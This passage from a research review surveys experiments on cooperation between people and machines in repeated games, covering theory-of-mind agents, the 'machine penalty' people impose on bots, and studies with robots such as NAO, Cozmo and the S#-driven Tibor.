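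### Whether deeper recursion pays

Some researchers define sophistication as the number of steps in a chain of "I think that you think". Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents at five levels. A level-0 agent tracks how often its partner makes each move and assumes nothing about the partner's reasoning. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is at level 0 and tries to work out what the partner expects. Agents at level 2 and above also estimate their partner's level, which they always assume is lower than their own.

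The agents played two games of up to 512 rounds. In hide and seek, one player wins by matching the other's move and the other wins by avoiding a match. Agents that reasoned more deeply generally beat those at lower levels in this game, although their advantage shrank as the gap in levels grew. In simulated evolution, the level-4 agents eliminated all the others.

The other game was battle of the sexes, where players gain by making the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. Two level-0 agents or two level-1 agents often failed to coordinate, but reasoning beyond level 2 brought no further benefit. Level-1 agents paired with deeper reasoners did best, since a partner who can predict your choice is helpful when you need to coordinate, though harmful in a contest. Evolution produced a population of about one third level 1 and two thirds level 2.

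In the centipede game, players take turns either ending the game or letting the potential gains grow. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, found that strategies with a bounded depth of reasoning also evolved in this game, as long as players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and higher future gains tempted them to continue.

Devaine and colleagues report that their agents defect at every level in the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent maximizes only its own payoff in the current round, and defection earns more whatever the partner does, so predicting the partner's move better doesn't change the agent's choice. The Reciprocator cooperates in the same game because its utility function includes the partner's payoff. Its theory of mind only determines which partners benefit from this.

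Designers also have to decide how generously an agent should act on what it infers. Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) studied players that estimate their opponent's strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players outperformed a larger set of reactive strategies when they were less altruistic than they judged their opponent to be. Being more generous than the opponent worked better when the benefits of cooperation were high relative to what players gave up by cooperating.

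### Partners outside the model's list of types

No person played against the Reciprocator in any of these simulations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that its principles could help machines cooperate with people. In the simulations, however, the agent's initial beliefs covered every type of player in the population, so it only had to work out which one it was facing. It would lose that advantage with a human partner. The results held when the researchers varied the initial 0.5 probability of "same type", but a partner whose type was missing from the agent's beliefs would be a harder test.

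In the giving game, a person could exploit the agent by alternating between giving and refusing, starting with a gift. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player can't fake a Reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but this pattern would fool the agent. Its belief in "same type" would move between 0.66 and 0.5 and never fall below 1/3, so it would give every time. For each pair of turns, the person would average 2.5 points, compared with 2 for always giving, while the agent would get only 0.5. A human observer would soon notice the pattern, but the agent can't because none of the three types it considers alternates.

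The agent can also penalise a forgiving partner. If it refuses by accident on the first turn and the person gives anyway, its belief that the person is altruistic rises to 0.93. The agent values only partners of its own type, so it stops giving and starts again only after the person refuses. This makes sense in an evolutionary contest, where agents gain by exploiting altruists, but it would be a flaw in a machine that deals with the public.

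A longer list of types might help, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose agents that discover new types. People's motives may need a much richer description than three categories. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn one another's values, uses a utility function with seven parameters. A machine would also need more rounds to distinguish among more possibilities, and it may not have many with each person.

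There is better evidence that people can infer a machine's motives. In an experiment that Qi describes, 19 students played games with changing payoffs against a computer they knew was selfish, and predicted its choices almost perfectly. Another 72 students faced a selfish, altruistic or spiteful computer without knowing which. Their predictions varied with the type of computer in the right direction, but by much less than the computers' choices did, as though the students expected any partner to be neutral or friendly. The computers' motives were fixed, so the students could learn what kind of partner they had, but nothing they did could make it more cooperative.

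## How people treat a partner they believe is a machine

Blonski and colleagues found that people cooperated less with a program that imitated past participants than with one another, even though the program played much as people do. Rahwan and Hu (2024) call this drop by its common name, the machine penalty, in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. A program can also draw less cooperation by playing badly, so the cleanest way to measure the penalty is to vary what people believe about their partner independently of how the partner plays.

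### True and false labels in a repeated game

In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 online workers played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, some with another person and others with S++, the learning algorithm that cannot send messages. About half received true information about their partner, and the rest false information.

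| Actual partner | Told it was a human | Told it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| S++ | 160 people | 188 people |

People cooperated 46% of the time with S++ and 41% of the time with another person. Most of this difference came from the later rounds, because cooperation between people declined during the game while S++ kept its partners' cooperation roughly constant.

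People cooperated about 10 percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. This drop more than cancelled the advantage of the S++ algorithm, which did better than a real human when people took it for one but worse when they knew it was a bot. Late in the game, the known bot caught up with pairs of people who knew they were playing a human, but only because cooperation in those pairs had fallen so much.

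In the first round, the label made no statistically significant difference. By the second and third rounds, people were significantly less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot, whether or not it had cooperated so far. The gap persisted for the rest of the 50 rounds. S++ itself may be part of the reason. Its aspiration level started at 3 points per round and fell further with people who knew it was a bot, which made it less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. Some early reluctance could therefore turn into a lasting gap.

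As a possible remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that, according to the data, people do better when they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved much like those who had heard only that their partner was a bot.

Not every experiment finds that labelling a partner as a machine reduces cooperation. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports no significant difference in cooperation between groups whose extra member was labelled "AI" and groups where that member was labelled "human". Hiding the label doesn't necessarily help a cooperative machine. Jiang (2025) ran experiments in which 975 people chose between human partners and bots that were more prosocial than the humans. When people couldn't see which was which, they attributed each group's behaviour to the other and did not favour the bots.

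### Exploitation in one-shot games

One possible explanation for the penalty is that people expect machines to be selfish. Another is that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared these explanations in nine experiments with online workers. All nine used one-shot games, in which nobody can punish a defection later. In the first four, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, and it did reproduce choices that people had made.

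In the Trust Game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or leave the decision to the second player, who can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are 100, 70, 30 and 0. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation earns each player 100 points, a player who defects always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

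| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectations was significant. People were as willing to trust an AI as a human when they moved first, but far less willing to reciprocate its trust when they moved second. The Stag Hunt result is evidence against the idea that people simply want to beat machines. In that game, defecting against a cooperator puts a player ahead of the partner but earns the player 50 fewer points than cooperating would, and people cooperated about as often with the AI as with a human.

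The prisoner's dilemma figures allow a rough estimate of how much expectations mattered. Among people who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with an AI. Among those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated with either. If as many people had expected cooperation from the AI as from a human, and the cooperation rates within each group had stayed the same, cooperation with the AI would have risen from 35.6% to about 38.5%, closing about 3 points of the 13-point gap between human and AI partners.

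The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken is weaker than that from the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With two-tailed tests, the gaps in those two games would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5% level, while the Trust game's gap of about 41 points would be significant under any reasonable test.

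A final experiment with 326 people used a new game in which the second player could take a risk to do the first player a favour, with no prospect of gain. The first player then chose between splitting four stars equally and keeping them all. Of the first players who received this favour, 43% shared with a human and 22% with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

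People reported their guilt after choosing, so it may not have caused the choice. Someone who has just taken all four stars has a reason to decide that taking them did no harm. Feeling less guilt could also be reasonable if a machine's loss harms nobody.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, told some people that their partners gained nothing. Students in Kunming, China, played 15 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 3, while defecting earned the player 1 unit and took 1 from the partner. A player whose partner always cooperates therefore gets 2 units by cooperating and 4 by defecting.

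| Partners | What students knew | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Other students | Nothing about how partners would play | 14.3% |
| Always-cooperating bots | Nothing about how partners would play | 31.3% |
| Always-cooperating bots | Partners always cooperate | 32.8% |
| Always-cooperating bots | Partners always cooperate, are bots and gain nothing | 17.3% |

Students in both treatments knew for certain that their partner would cooperate, so low expectations can't explain the drop from 32.8% to 17.3%. The drop was concentrated among students whom a questionnaire classified as concerned for others. Their cooperation rate was 48% when they knew only that partners always cooperated, and 28% when they also knew about the bots. Among students concerned mainly with their own earnings, the rates were 17% and 12%, a difference that was not significant.

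However, students in the last treatment learned both that their partners were bots and that the bots gained nothing, so either fact could have caused the drop. These 120 students were also a separate group from the 122 who took part in all three other treatments. The separate group showed less concern for others on the questionnaire, which students completed after playing. Learning about the bots may have lowered their scores, or they may have been less generous to begin with.

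von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, separated the two facts by varying who received the machine's earnings. Their experiment had 1,198 participants, of whom 899 made decisions. These people chose between pairs of payoff divisions, one better for themselves and the other better for their counterpart. In some conditions the counterpart had moved first, in a way that helped or hurt them. Each person made 30 choices without feedback, so generosity couldn't pay off later. The games were not prisoner's dilemmas, but they test directly whether people care who loses.

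| Counterpart | Who received its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | An uninvolved participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants received no information | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

The gap between a human counterpart and a machine that earned nothing for anyone was about 20 points. It shrank by 14 or 15 points when a person received the machine's earnings, so the belief that no one is harmed accounts for most of the gap in these games. About 6 points remained, and Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine in the middle makes the person who benefits seem more distant.

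Of the 160 studies of human–machine cooperation that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, 132 didn't tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. People who weren't told behaved as if the machine kept the money, and a follow-up survey suggested that people form self-serving beliefs about this. The penalties in those 132 studies may therefore be larger than the penalty for a machine that openly acts for someone.

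People sometimes exploit a machine even when it earns money for a person or institution. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the Trust game and told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, people still exploited it. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, used an artificial agent that played on behalf of a person. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a human and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

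The one-shot result conflicts with that of Karpus and colleagues, whose AI did not play the prisoner's dilemma on anyone's behalf. A human beneficiary might remove a modest one-shot penalty. But Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues compared humans with only one kind of agent, so their experiment can't show how much worse people would have treated an agent that played for nobody. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar finding for AI that makes decisions on people's behalf. These people's partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew about the AI, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

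### What a more capable machine could change

Low expectations have the least support of the three explanations, although they would be the easiest for a better machine to overcome, since it could prove itself reliable. If doubt about the machine were the main problem, steady cooperation from it should close the gap. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found the opposite in two experiments with 4,171 American adults.

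Participants first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner whom the experimenters described as either a bot or a human. In fact, every partner was a program that always cooperated, always defected, played tit-for-tat or moved at random. The programs behaved the same under both labels, but the "bot" label reduced the odds of cooperation by 65% in the first study and 48% in the second. With partners that always cooperated, the gap in cooperation between the two labels grew over the rounds.

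When partners always defected, people came to cooperate more with those they believed were bots than with those they believed were human. Harrell and Traeger suggest that people may have been trying to coax the bot into cooperating, or that they accept behaviour from a bot that they would resent in a person. Students who knew they were playing a program were similarly lenient in Wang and colleagues' extortion experiment. People may feel less anger towards a machine as well as less guilt.

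Expectations could still matter in a way that Karpus and colleagues didn't measure. They asked people to predict a single choice, but in a repeated game, how the partner will respond to a defection also matters. Someone may expect a machine to cooperate now and to keep cooperating however they treat it. A machine can correct that belief by retaliating, and tit-for-tat is capable enough to do so.

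Retaliation also makes exploitation a losing strategy if the game is likely enough to continue. The choice then resembles the Stag Hunt, in which defecting against a cooperator brings no gain. Karpus and colleagues found no significant penalty in that game. By that logic, the penalty should shrink when a machine reciprocates and the game is long.

People evidently cooperate more with machines that reciprocate, but so far they still cooperate less with them than with partners they believe are human. S++ punishes prolonged defection, yet people who knew it was a bot still cooperated less with it over 50 rounds. In Harrell and Traeger's second study, tit-for-tat drew much more cooperation than random play, but the "bot" label reduced cooperation more for tit-for-tat than for random play.

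Making a machine better at the game does not change people's belief that no one is harmed. Whoever deploys the machine decides who receives its earnings and whether to tell the other players, and a three-line program can play on a person's behalf just as a language model can. Greater sophistication may have more effect on guilt. A body is apparently not enough, since people have also cooperated less with physical robots than with humans. But in some experiments where people could converse with a language model, including the early play that Anwar and Georgalos observed, they did not cooperate less with it than with humans.

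### Effects on later play with people

After ten rounds with the program, Harrell and Traeger's participants played ten more with a real person. Those who had started with a supposed bot cooperated less with this person than those who had started with a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating were 52% lower in the first study and 26% lower in the second, after adjusting for how much participants had cooperated in the first ten rounds.

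In the first study, people who had played a bot were more likely to doubt that their new partner was real, which could have explained why they cooperated less. Harrell and Traeger had paired people who had faced the same label and strategy, so two people who had both just played a partner who always defected might have mistaken each other for bots. In the second study, they paired people at random. The difference in suspicion disappeared, but people who had played a bot still cooperated less.

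The first partner's strategy also affected cooperation with the new person, by about the same amount whichever label the first partner had. Compared with people whose first partner had moved at random, those who had faced tit-for-tat had three times the odds of cooperating in the first study and nearly twice the odds in the second. In the second study, this benefit disappeared by the fifth round. The harm from a partner who always defected took longer to appear but lasted until the end.

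A good rule can therefore offset the label's effect, at least for a while. Multiplying the two effects gives odds of cooperating early in the new game that are about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high for people who had played a tit-for-tat bot as for people who had played a supposed human moving at random. Neither study included people who went straight to a human partner, so it is unclear whether a tit-for-tat bot leaves people more cooperative than no bot at all.

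Harrell and Traeger think that playing with a bot reduces empathy, and that the effect lingers. In the second study, they measured empathy after people learned whether their first partner was a human or a bot, but before play began. People about to play a bot reported less empathy towards it, and those who reported less also cooperated less with the human they met later. Adjusting for empathy reduced the estimated drop in the odds of cooperating from 26% to 18%, so empathy explains only part of the carry-over. The experimenters didn't vary empathy directly, and people who feel little for a bot may be less cooperative in general.

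## Experiments with physical robots

Harrell and Traeger's results suggest that people cooperate less with bots partly because they feel less empathy for them. People might cooperate more with a physical robot. *Human–Robot Cooperation in Economic Games* (Hsieh, Chaudhury and Cross, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people showed more empathy towards a robot in the room than towards one on a screen. A robot can also gesture, speak and look at the person it is playing with. The robots in this section's experiments range from a toy that moved at random to a mechanical arm that ran a learning algorithm and announced its plans.

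### Robots that did not respond

Hsieh and colleagues had 70 people in Glasgow play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a small screen for a face. Cozmo cooperated in ten rounds and defected in ten, in random order, whatever the person did. To make the game seem to matter to the robot, the experimenter told participants the researchers would erase Cozmo's memory if it lost.

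Half of the participants played with payoffs of 10, 7, 1 and 0 coins, which favour cooperation, and half with payoffs of 10, 6, 4 and 0, which favour it less. Cooperating with a partner that moves at random earns less than defecting, with an average of 3.5 coins per round against 5.5 in the first version and 3 against 7 in the second. People still cooperated 40% of the time in the first version and 34% in the second, a difference that was not significant. Cooperation was much higher in the first round, at 80% and 57%.

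Hsieh and colleagues' evidence only weakly supports their conclusion that people reciprocated the robot's moves regardless of the payoffs. Their statistical model implies that a typical participant in the first version cooperated about 42% of the time after Cozmo had cooperated and 30% after it had defected, a difference that only just reached significance. In the second version the figures are 28% and 30%, which show no sign of reciprocity. The contrast between the two versions was not significant either, so it is unclear whether people reciprocated in both.

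Cozmo chose its moves at random, but 56 of the 70 participants thought it had a strategy. Twenty-four of them believed it was responding to their own moves, and 18 saw a deliberate plan, such as winning their trust to betray them later. On average they guessed that Cozmo had cooperated 49.6% of the time, so they were not simply inattentive. Axelrod worried that a complicated program would look random to its partner, but people can also make the opposite mistake and see purpose in a random program.

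Seeing a robot make a single move can affect whether a child cooperates with it. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025) had children aged 8 to 10 play a version of the Stag Hunt with LEGO bricks. A child could keep three bricks or risk them. If the child and the robot both took the risk, each ended up with five, but a child who took it alone ended up with none. Each child first watched a Dash robot, which the researchers controlled remotely, play with another child who had secret instructions to cooperate. Of the 58 children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who saw it keep its bricks.

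On average, taking the risk is worthwhile only if the robot is at least 60% likely to cooperate, since 0.6 × 5 = 3. More than a third of the children took the risk with a robot that had just let someone else down. Neto and colleagues suggest that the novelty of playing with a robot may have made some of them more willing. The experiment had no human partner for comparison.

The researchers then simulated learning algorithms playing a long series of such children, each of whom had watched the previous game. An algorithm that always cooperated would average about 4.05 bricks (0.81 × 5), compared with 3 for one that never cooperated. Two of the three standard algorithms learned to cooperate, while the third did so reliably only when the reward for mutual cooperation was larger. The researchers did not test a learning robot with real children, who might also have changed their behaviour as they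 got used to it.

### Tit-for-tat and a more forgiving rule

Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, compared a reciprocal rule with random play. Thirty people in New Zealand sat across a table from NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator, and another 30 sat across from an actor they believed was a fellow participant. Everyone played ten rounds with a partner using tit-for-tat and ten with a partner that cooperated five times in a scripted, random-looking order.

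Players started each game with NZ$6.50 and could lose money in each round. Mutual cooperation cost each player 30 cents and mutual defection cost each 50 cents. If only one player cooperated, that player lost a dollar and the other lost nothing. The table gives averages per ten-round game.

| | Robot | Human actor | Tit-for-tat | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the participant cooperated | 4.15 | 5.82 | 5.73 | 4.23 |
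| Times the participant copied the partner's last move | 5.30 | 5.07 | 5.65 | 4.72 |
| Money the participant had left | $2.55 | $2.39 | $2.65 | $2.30 |
| Money both players had left | $4.05 | $4.64 | $4.81 | $3.83 |

Participants' cooperation rate was 17 percentage points lower with the robot than with the actor, and 15 points higher when the partner played tit-for-tat than when it played randomly. The partner's strategy therefore affected cooperation about as much as whether the partner was human. The partner also earned more with tit-for-tat, about $2.16 compared with $1.53 for random play.

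Tit-for-tat was the more profitable partner because of how people played. Someone who defected in every round against the random partner would have kept $4.00, more than the $3.50 left after ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Participants instead cooperated with the random partner about 40% of the time, which gained them nothing.

Sandoval and colleagues also report that people reciprocated equally with robots and humans, but their measure of reciprocity is poor. They counted how often a participant's move matched the partner's previous move. Ten rounds allow nine matches, and a person who ignored a random partner would get about 4.5 by chance. The actual average was 4.72. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a person who cooperates in every round scores nine out of nine without paying any attention to the partner's moves. Equal scores for robots and humans are therefore weak evidence that people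 treat the two alike.

After each game, participants proposed how to split $2 with the same partner. They offered the actor an even split 53 times out of 60 and the robot 43 times out of 60. The partner's strategy hardly affected these offers, even though tit-for-tat had raised cooperation during the game. Participants offered 49 even splits to partners that played tit-for-tat and 47 to partners that played randomly.

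In *Human-Robot Trust and Cooperation Through a Game Theoretic Framework*, Paeng, Wu and Boerkoel (2016) used a more forgiving rule and a game that separates trust from cooperation. In each round, both players start with ten coins and entrust some of them to each other. Each then keeps the partner's coins or returns them, and returned coins double. If one player entrusts three coins, the other entrusts five and both return them, they finish with 13 and 15 coins. The number of coins a player entrusts measures trust, and returning the partner's coins counts as cooperation.

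The program used tit-for-two-tats to decide whether to keep a person's coins. It entrusted the person with three coins at first and more as long as both players returned them, but only one after any defection. It was set to defect in round eight of 16, unless it had already done so, to test whether trust would recover.

The 229 participants played online, and the "robot" that half of them faced was only a label. They returned coins at almost the same rate under both labels, so there was no machine penalty in cooperation in this experiment. People entrusted slightly more to the supposed robot. Both groups began at 5.0 coins, and by round eight they entrusted an average of 7.2 to the robot and 6.8 to the human. Trust in the robot also recovered faster after the betrayal. This may be because people felt less rivalry towards it. Of those who played the "robot", 9% said their main aim was to beat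 their opponent, compared with 24% of those who played the "human".

In *Trust and Cooperation in Human-Robot Decision Making* (2016), Wu, Paeng and colleagues added a laboratory version with 32 students. Half of them played with a real NAO robot, which stood next to the computer and spoke its moves aloud. Trust developed similarly with both kinds of partner. After the betrayal, cooperation with NAO fell 8 points below cooperation with the supposed human. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may respond differently to a robot they can see. But with 16 students in each group, one student can change a round's cooperation rate by 6 points, so the gap could easily be chance.

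### Emotional displays

Tit-for-tat shows a partner what the machine will do but conveys no emotional reaction to the result. *Emotional Expressions of Real Humanoid Robots and Their Influence on Human Decision-Making* (Takahashi, Kayukawa and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that varied only the robot's emotional display. The NAO robot made a fixed series of moves for five rounds, then played tit-for-tat for 20. After each round it reacted with gestures, coloured lights in its eyes and short phrases in a child's voice.

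| Result of the round | Cooperative display | Competitive display |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Joy | None |
| Only the robot cooperated | Anger | Strong sadness |
| Only the person cooperated | Shame | Joy |
| Neither cooperated | Sadness | Slight sadness |

Fifty-seven Japanese students played one game with each display and one with a robot that showed no emotion. Over the 20 tit-for-tat rounds, they cooperated 57% of the time with the cooperative display and 46% with each of the other two. The competitive display may have had no effect because students didn't see it as competitive. They rated it near the middle of a scale from cooperative to competitive.

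The payoffs make the cooperation rates harder to interpret. Players earned 7 points for defecting against a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 3 for cooperating alone. A student who alternated between cooperation and defection against tit-for-tat would earn 7 and 3 in turn, the same average as steady cooperation, so rates near 50% could partly reflect students who alternated. The cooperative display discourages this, because the robot shows anger when the student defects alone, but the experiment didn't test whether the display would also work where alternating earns less than steady cooperation.

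The same students also met all three versions of the robot. The experimenters changed its clothes between games, but acknowledge that some students may have thought they were playing one robot throughout. An earlier, smaller experiment by Kayukawa and colleagues found no effect of emotional displays on cooperation. Takahashi and colleagues attributed this to the small sample and inconsistent instructions, and had the robot deliver the instructions in the later experiment.

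### A few words after a bad result

Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, tested whether speech could repair cooperation after a bad start. Students in Milan first made one move online, without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. Each player had €3 and could keep it or give it to the partner, who would receive double. Two cooperators therefore got €6 each, two defectors got €3 each, and a lone defector got €9 while the cooperator got nothing.

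About a week later, 490 of the students came to the laboratory and met their partner, either a NAO robot or a PhD student working for the experimenters. A screen showed the result of the first round. If the two players had not both cooperated, there was a 50% chance that the partner would apologize, reprimand the student or express disappointment. The two then played again. The table shows how often the 305 students in the main analysis cooperated in this second round.

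| Partner | No comment | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 56% | 74% |
| Robot | 38% | 63% |

A robot that commented on the result got more cooperation than a human who didn't. In Maggioni and Rossignoli's statistical models, having a robot partner reduced the probability of cooperation by 17 to 18 percentage points, and hearing a comment raised it by 20 to 22.

They found no significant difference between the effect of a comment from a robot and one from a human, and concluded that the effect doesn't depend on which kind of partner makes the comment. But the estimated difference is about 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 24 points either way, so comments could be considerably more effective from one kind of partner than from the other. The data better support the finding that a comment helps even when it comes from a robot.

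Maggioni and Rossignoli write that a suitable comment may have its effect by making the robot seem more human, or simply by reminding people that cooperation is the decent thing to do. To separate the two explanations, they suggest playing the comment as a recorded announcement instead of having the partner say it. The robot greeted students in both conditions, so hearing it talk was not enough to produce the effect.

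The robot did little on its own, since an experimenter in another room pressed a button to make NAO speak a prepared sentence. Students also couldn't use the comments to predict what the partner would do next, because the experimenters had set the partners to cooperate half the time. In a longer game, students might have noticed this and stopped listening.

### Efficient and safe cooperation in the Block Dilemma

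In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) used the most capable robot in these experiments. It ran S#, the learning algorithm that picks among ready-made strategies and can announce its plans. They wanted to know why S# cooperates well with people when it can talk and often fails when it can't.

Their game, the Block Dilemma, is a version of the block-picking game that Crandall and colleagues had used with S#. Each player ends up with three of the nine blocks. A player whose blocks all have the same colour or shape, or have nothing in common, earns their total value. A player with any other combination loses a quarter of that value. Each player can therefore spoil the other's set by taking a block the other needs.

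The players can cooperate in two main ways. In what Whiting and colleagues call aloof cooperation, both collect sets of moderate value in every round. In efficient cooperation, one player takes the valuable squares and the other the triangles, and they swap in the next round. This gives both a higher average, but whoever takes the triangles first has to trust the other to swap. A player can also bully the other by insisting on the squares every time.

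Twenty pairs of people played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Ten pairs could talk freely. The others could not communicate, and blinders on the table kept them from seeing each other's faces. Most rounds ended in some form of cooperation in both groups, but none of the silent pairs ever achieved efficient cooperation. Their cooperation was aloof, and they earned $0.67 per person per round, compared with $1.08 for the pairs who could talk.

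Talk helped people find the efficient solution as well as agree on it. In one pair, the player who picked first took the squares for several rounds, reasoning that the other player could do nothing about it. The partner wondered aloud, in a friendly way, whether retaliation might be a good idea, then retaliated, so neither got a valid set that round. From then on they took turns. But talk didn't always lead to the best answer. Another pair agreed before the first round to take turns with the red and blue blocks, and never checked whether something else would earn more.

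The researchers then ran 40 simulated games between two copies of S# with messages and 40 without. The copies often reached efficient cooperation even without messages, and almost never settled for aloof cooperation. They took longer than people to settle on a solution and bullied each other more often. Without messages, S# often found a more profitable solution with a copy of itself than people found with each other.

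### Why the better learner did worse with people

For the third study, Whiting and colleagues installed S# in Tibor, a robot arm with cameras, a gripper and a screen that displayed a face. Forty-five people played 15 rounds with it. All of them could speak to Tibor using a list of set phrases, and S# took their proposals into account. The conditions differed in whether Tibor stated its plans and what it expected of the person, and in whether it showed what the researchers called a personal touch, which included facial expressions, eyes that followed the person, and remarks about its feelings. About a quarter of the participants got both, and a similar number got neither.

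When Tibor gave neither kind of signal, only about 25% of rounds ended in cooperation, and three of 12 people cooperated efficiently for two rounds in a row. Cooperation was more than twice as common in each of the other conditions. The personal touch alone, meaning Tibor's face and remarks about feelings, significantly increased cooperation even though it contained no proposal. Statements about strategy did more than the personal touch to increase efficient cooperation.

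| Tibor's communication | Person's earnings per round | Tibor's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Did not state its strategy | $0.46 | $0.76 |
| Stated its strategy | $0.76 | $1.04 |

People playing with a Tibor that stated its strategy earned slightly more than people in silent human pairs, but much less than people who could talk freely with each other, partly because Tibor often demanded more than its share. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could state its strategy, Tibor proposed that it always get the squares, while people made the equivalent demand in four.

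Most participants knew about the efficient solution. Thirty-six of the 45 proposed or agreed to it at some point, although only 12 made it their first proposal. When Tibor gave any kind of signal, 23 of the 28 pairs that discussed the solution achieved it, compared with only three of the eight people who proposed it when Tibor gave none. Two of the other five suggested taking turns and then refused to give up the squares when Tibor's turn came. Another tried to follow the plan for three rounds while Tibor tried to bully them.

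These failures might have come more from people's attitudes to robots than from S#. To test this, the researchers repeated the silent human experiment with ten new participants and a human partner who secretly picked whichever blocks S# chose. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. People fought with this partner significantly more than silent human pairs fought with each other, and earned only about half as much. The drop in overall cooperation was not quite significant, but each group had only ten pairs. The participants thought they were playing with an ordinary person, so a machine penalty can't explain the fighting.

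Whiting and colleagues favour an explanation based on S#'s aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as achievable. This level starts high, above what aloof cooperation yields, so S# generally rules out that solution early in the game and tries to take turns with the squares or bully its partner. A person who can't tell which of these is happening has good reason to play safe or resist. S# accepts the safe solution of aloof cooperation only after enough bad rounds have lowered its aspirations, and 15 rounds leave little time for that. Two copies of S# avoid the problem because both aim for the same kind of solution.

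S#'s advantage over people in this game therefore also makes it a difficult partner. Whiting and colleagues suggest that a machine could predict when people will prefer a safer solution and go along with it, though this needs an accurate model of human behaviour and might earn both players less. Alternatively, it could keep aiming for the efficient solution and make it seem less risky, as Tibor's statements about strategy appear to have done. The human experiments did not test any simple rules. A robot that offered aloof cooperation from the start and retaliated if the person broke it might have done better than a silent S#, at least over 15 rounds.

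### Separating the robot's strategy from its abilities

The experiments with robots are better evidence about individual features than about sophistication in general, because none varied a robot's strategy and abilities independently.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the researchers varied | How the robot operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 70 | Payoffs | Random moves |
| Neto and colleagues | 116 | One earlier move | Remote control |
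| Sandoval and colleagues | 60 | Robot or human, strategy | Hidden operator |
| Wu and colleagues, laboratory | 32 | Robot or supposed human | Fixed program |
| Takahashi and colleagues | 57 | Emotional display | Fixed program |
| Maggioni and Rossignoli | 305 | Robot or human, comment | Preset moves, speech started by button |
| Whiting and colleagues, Tibor | 45 | Statements of strategy, personal touch | Learning algorithm |

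Sandoval and colleagues changed the robot's rule for playing but didn't have it speak, whereas Takahashi and colleagues had their robot display emotions but always used the same rule. The 15-point gain from tit-for-tat in the first experiment can't be directly compared with the 11-point gain from a cooperative display in the second, because the games, payoffs and participants were all different. The two gains can't be added together either, because the effect of a display may depend on the rule. A display of shame might have more effect when a robot defects at random, since it has more to apologise for, or it might soon lose its effect because the robot keeps defecting.

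Experiments with a hidden operator can show how people respond to a robot they believe is acting by itself, but not whether a robot could recognise a bad result, choose a suitable comment and deliver it at the right moment without help. Tibor came closest to doing this, but it recognised only a fixed list of phrases and sometimes had to ask the person to help it recover from errors.

Robot experiments have also mostly involved one person at a time. In *Proposing a Game Theory Approach to Explore Group Dynamics with Social Robots*, Pusceddu (2026) plans to have two people and a robot play 50 rounds of a public goods game. Players contribute to a common pool, which grows by a fixed factor and is then shared equally. The robot will always contribute at least the previous round's average, and in one condition it will also give spoken feedback and use facial expressions. Comparing the conditions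 should show what this social behaviour adds to the cooperative rule over a much longer game than most of those above. Measuring the rule's own effect would require another condition with a less cooperative robot.

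## Language models as partners in repeated games

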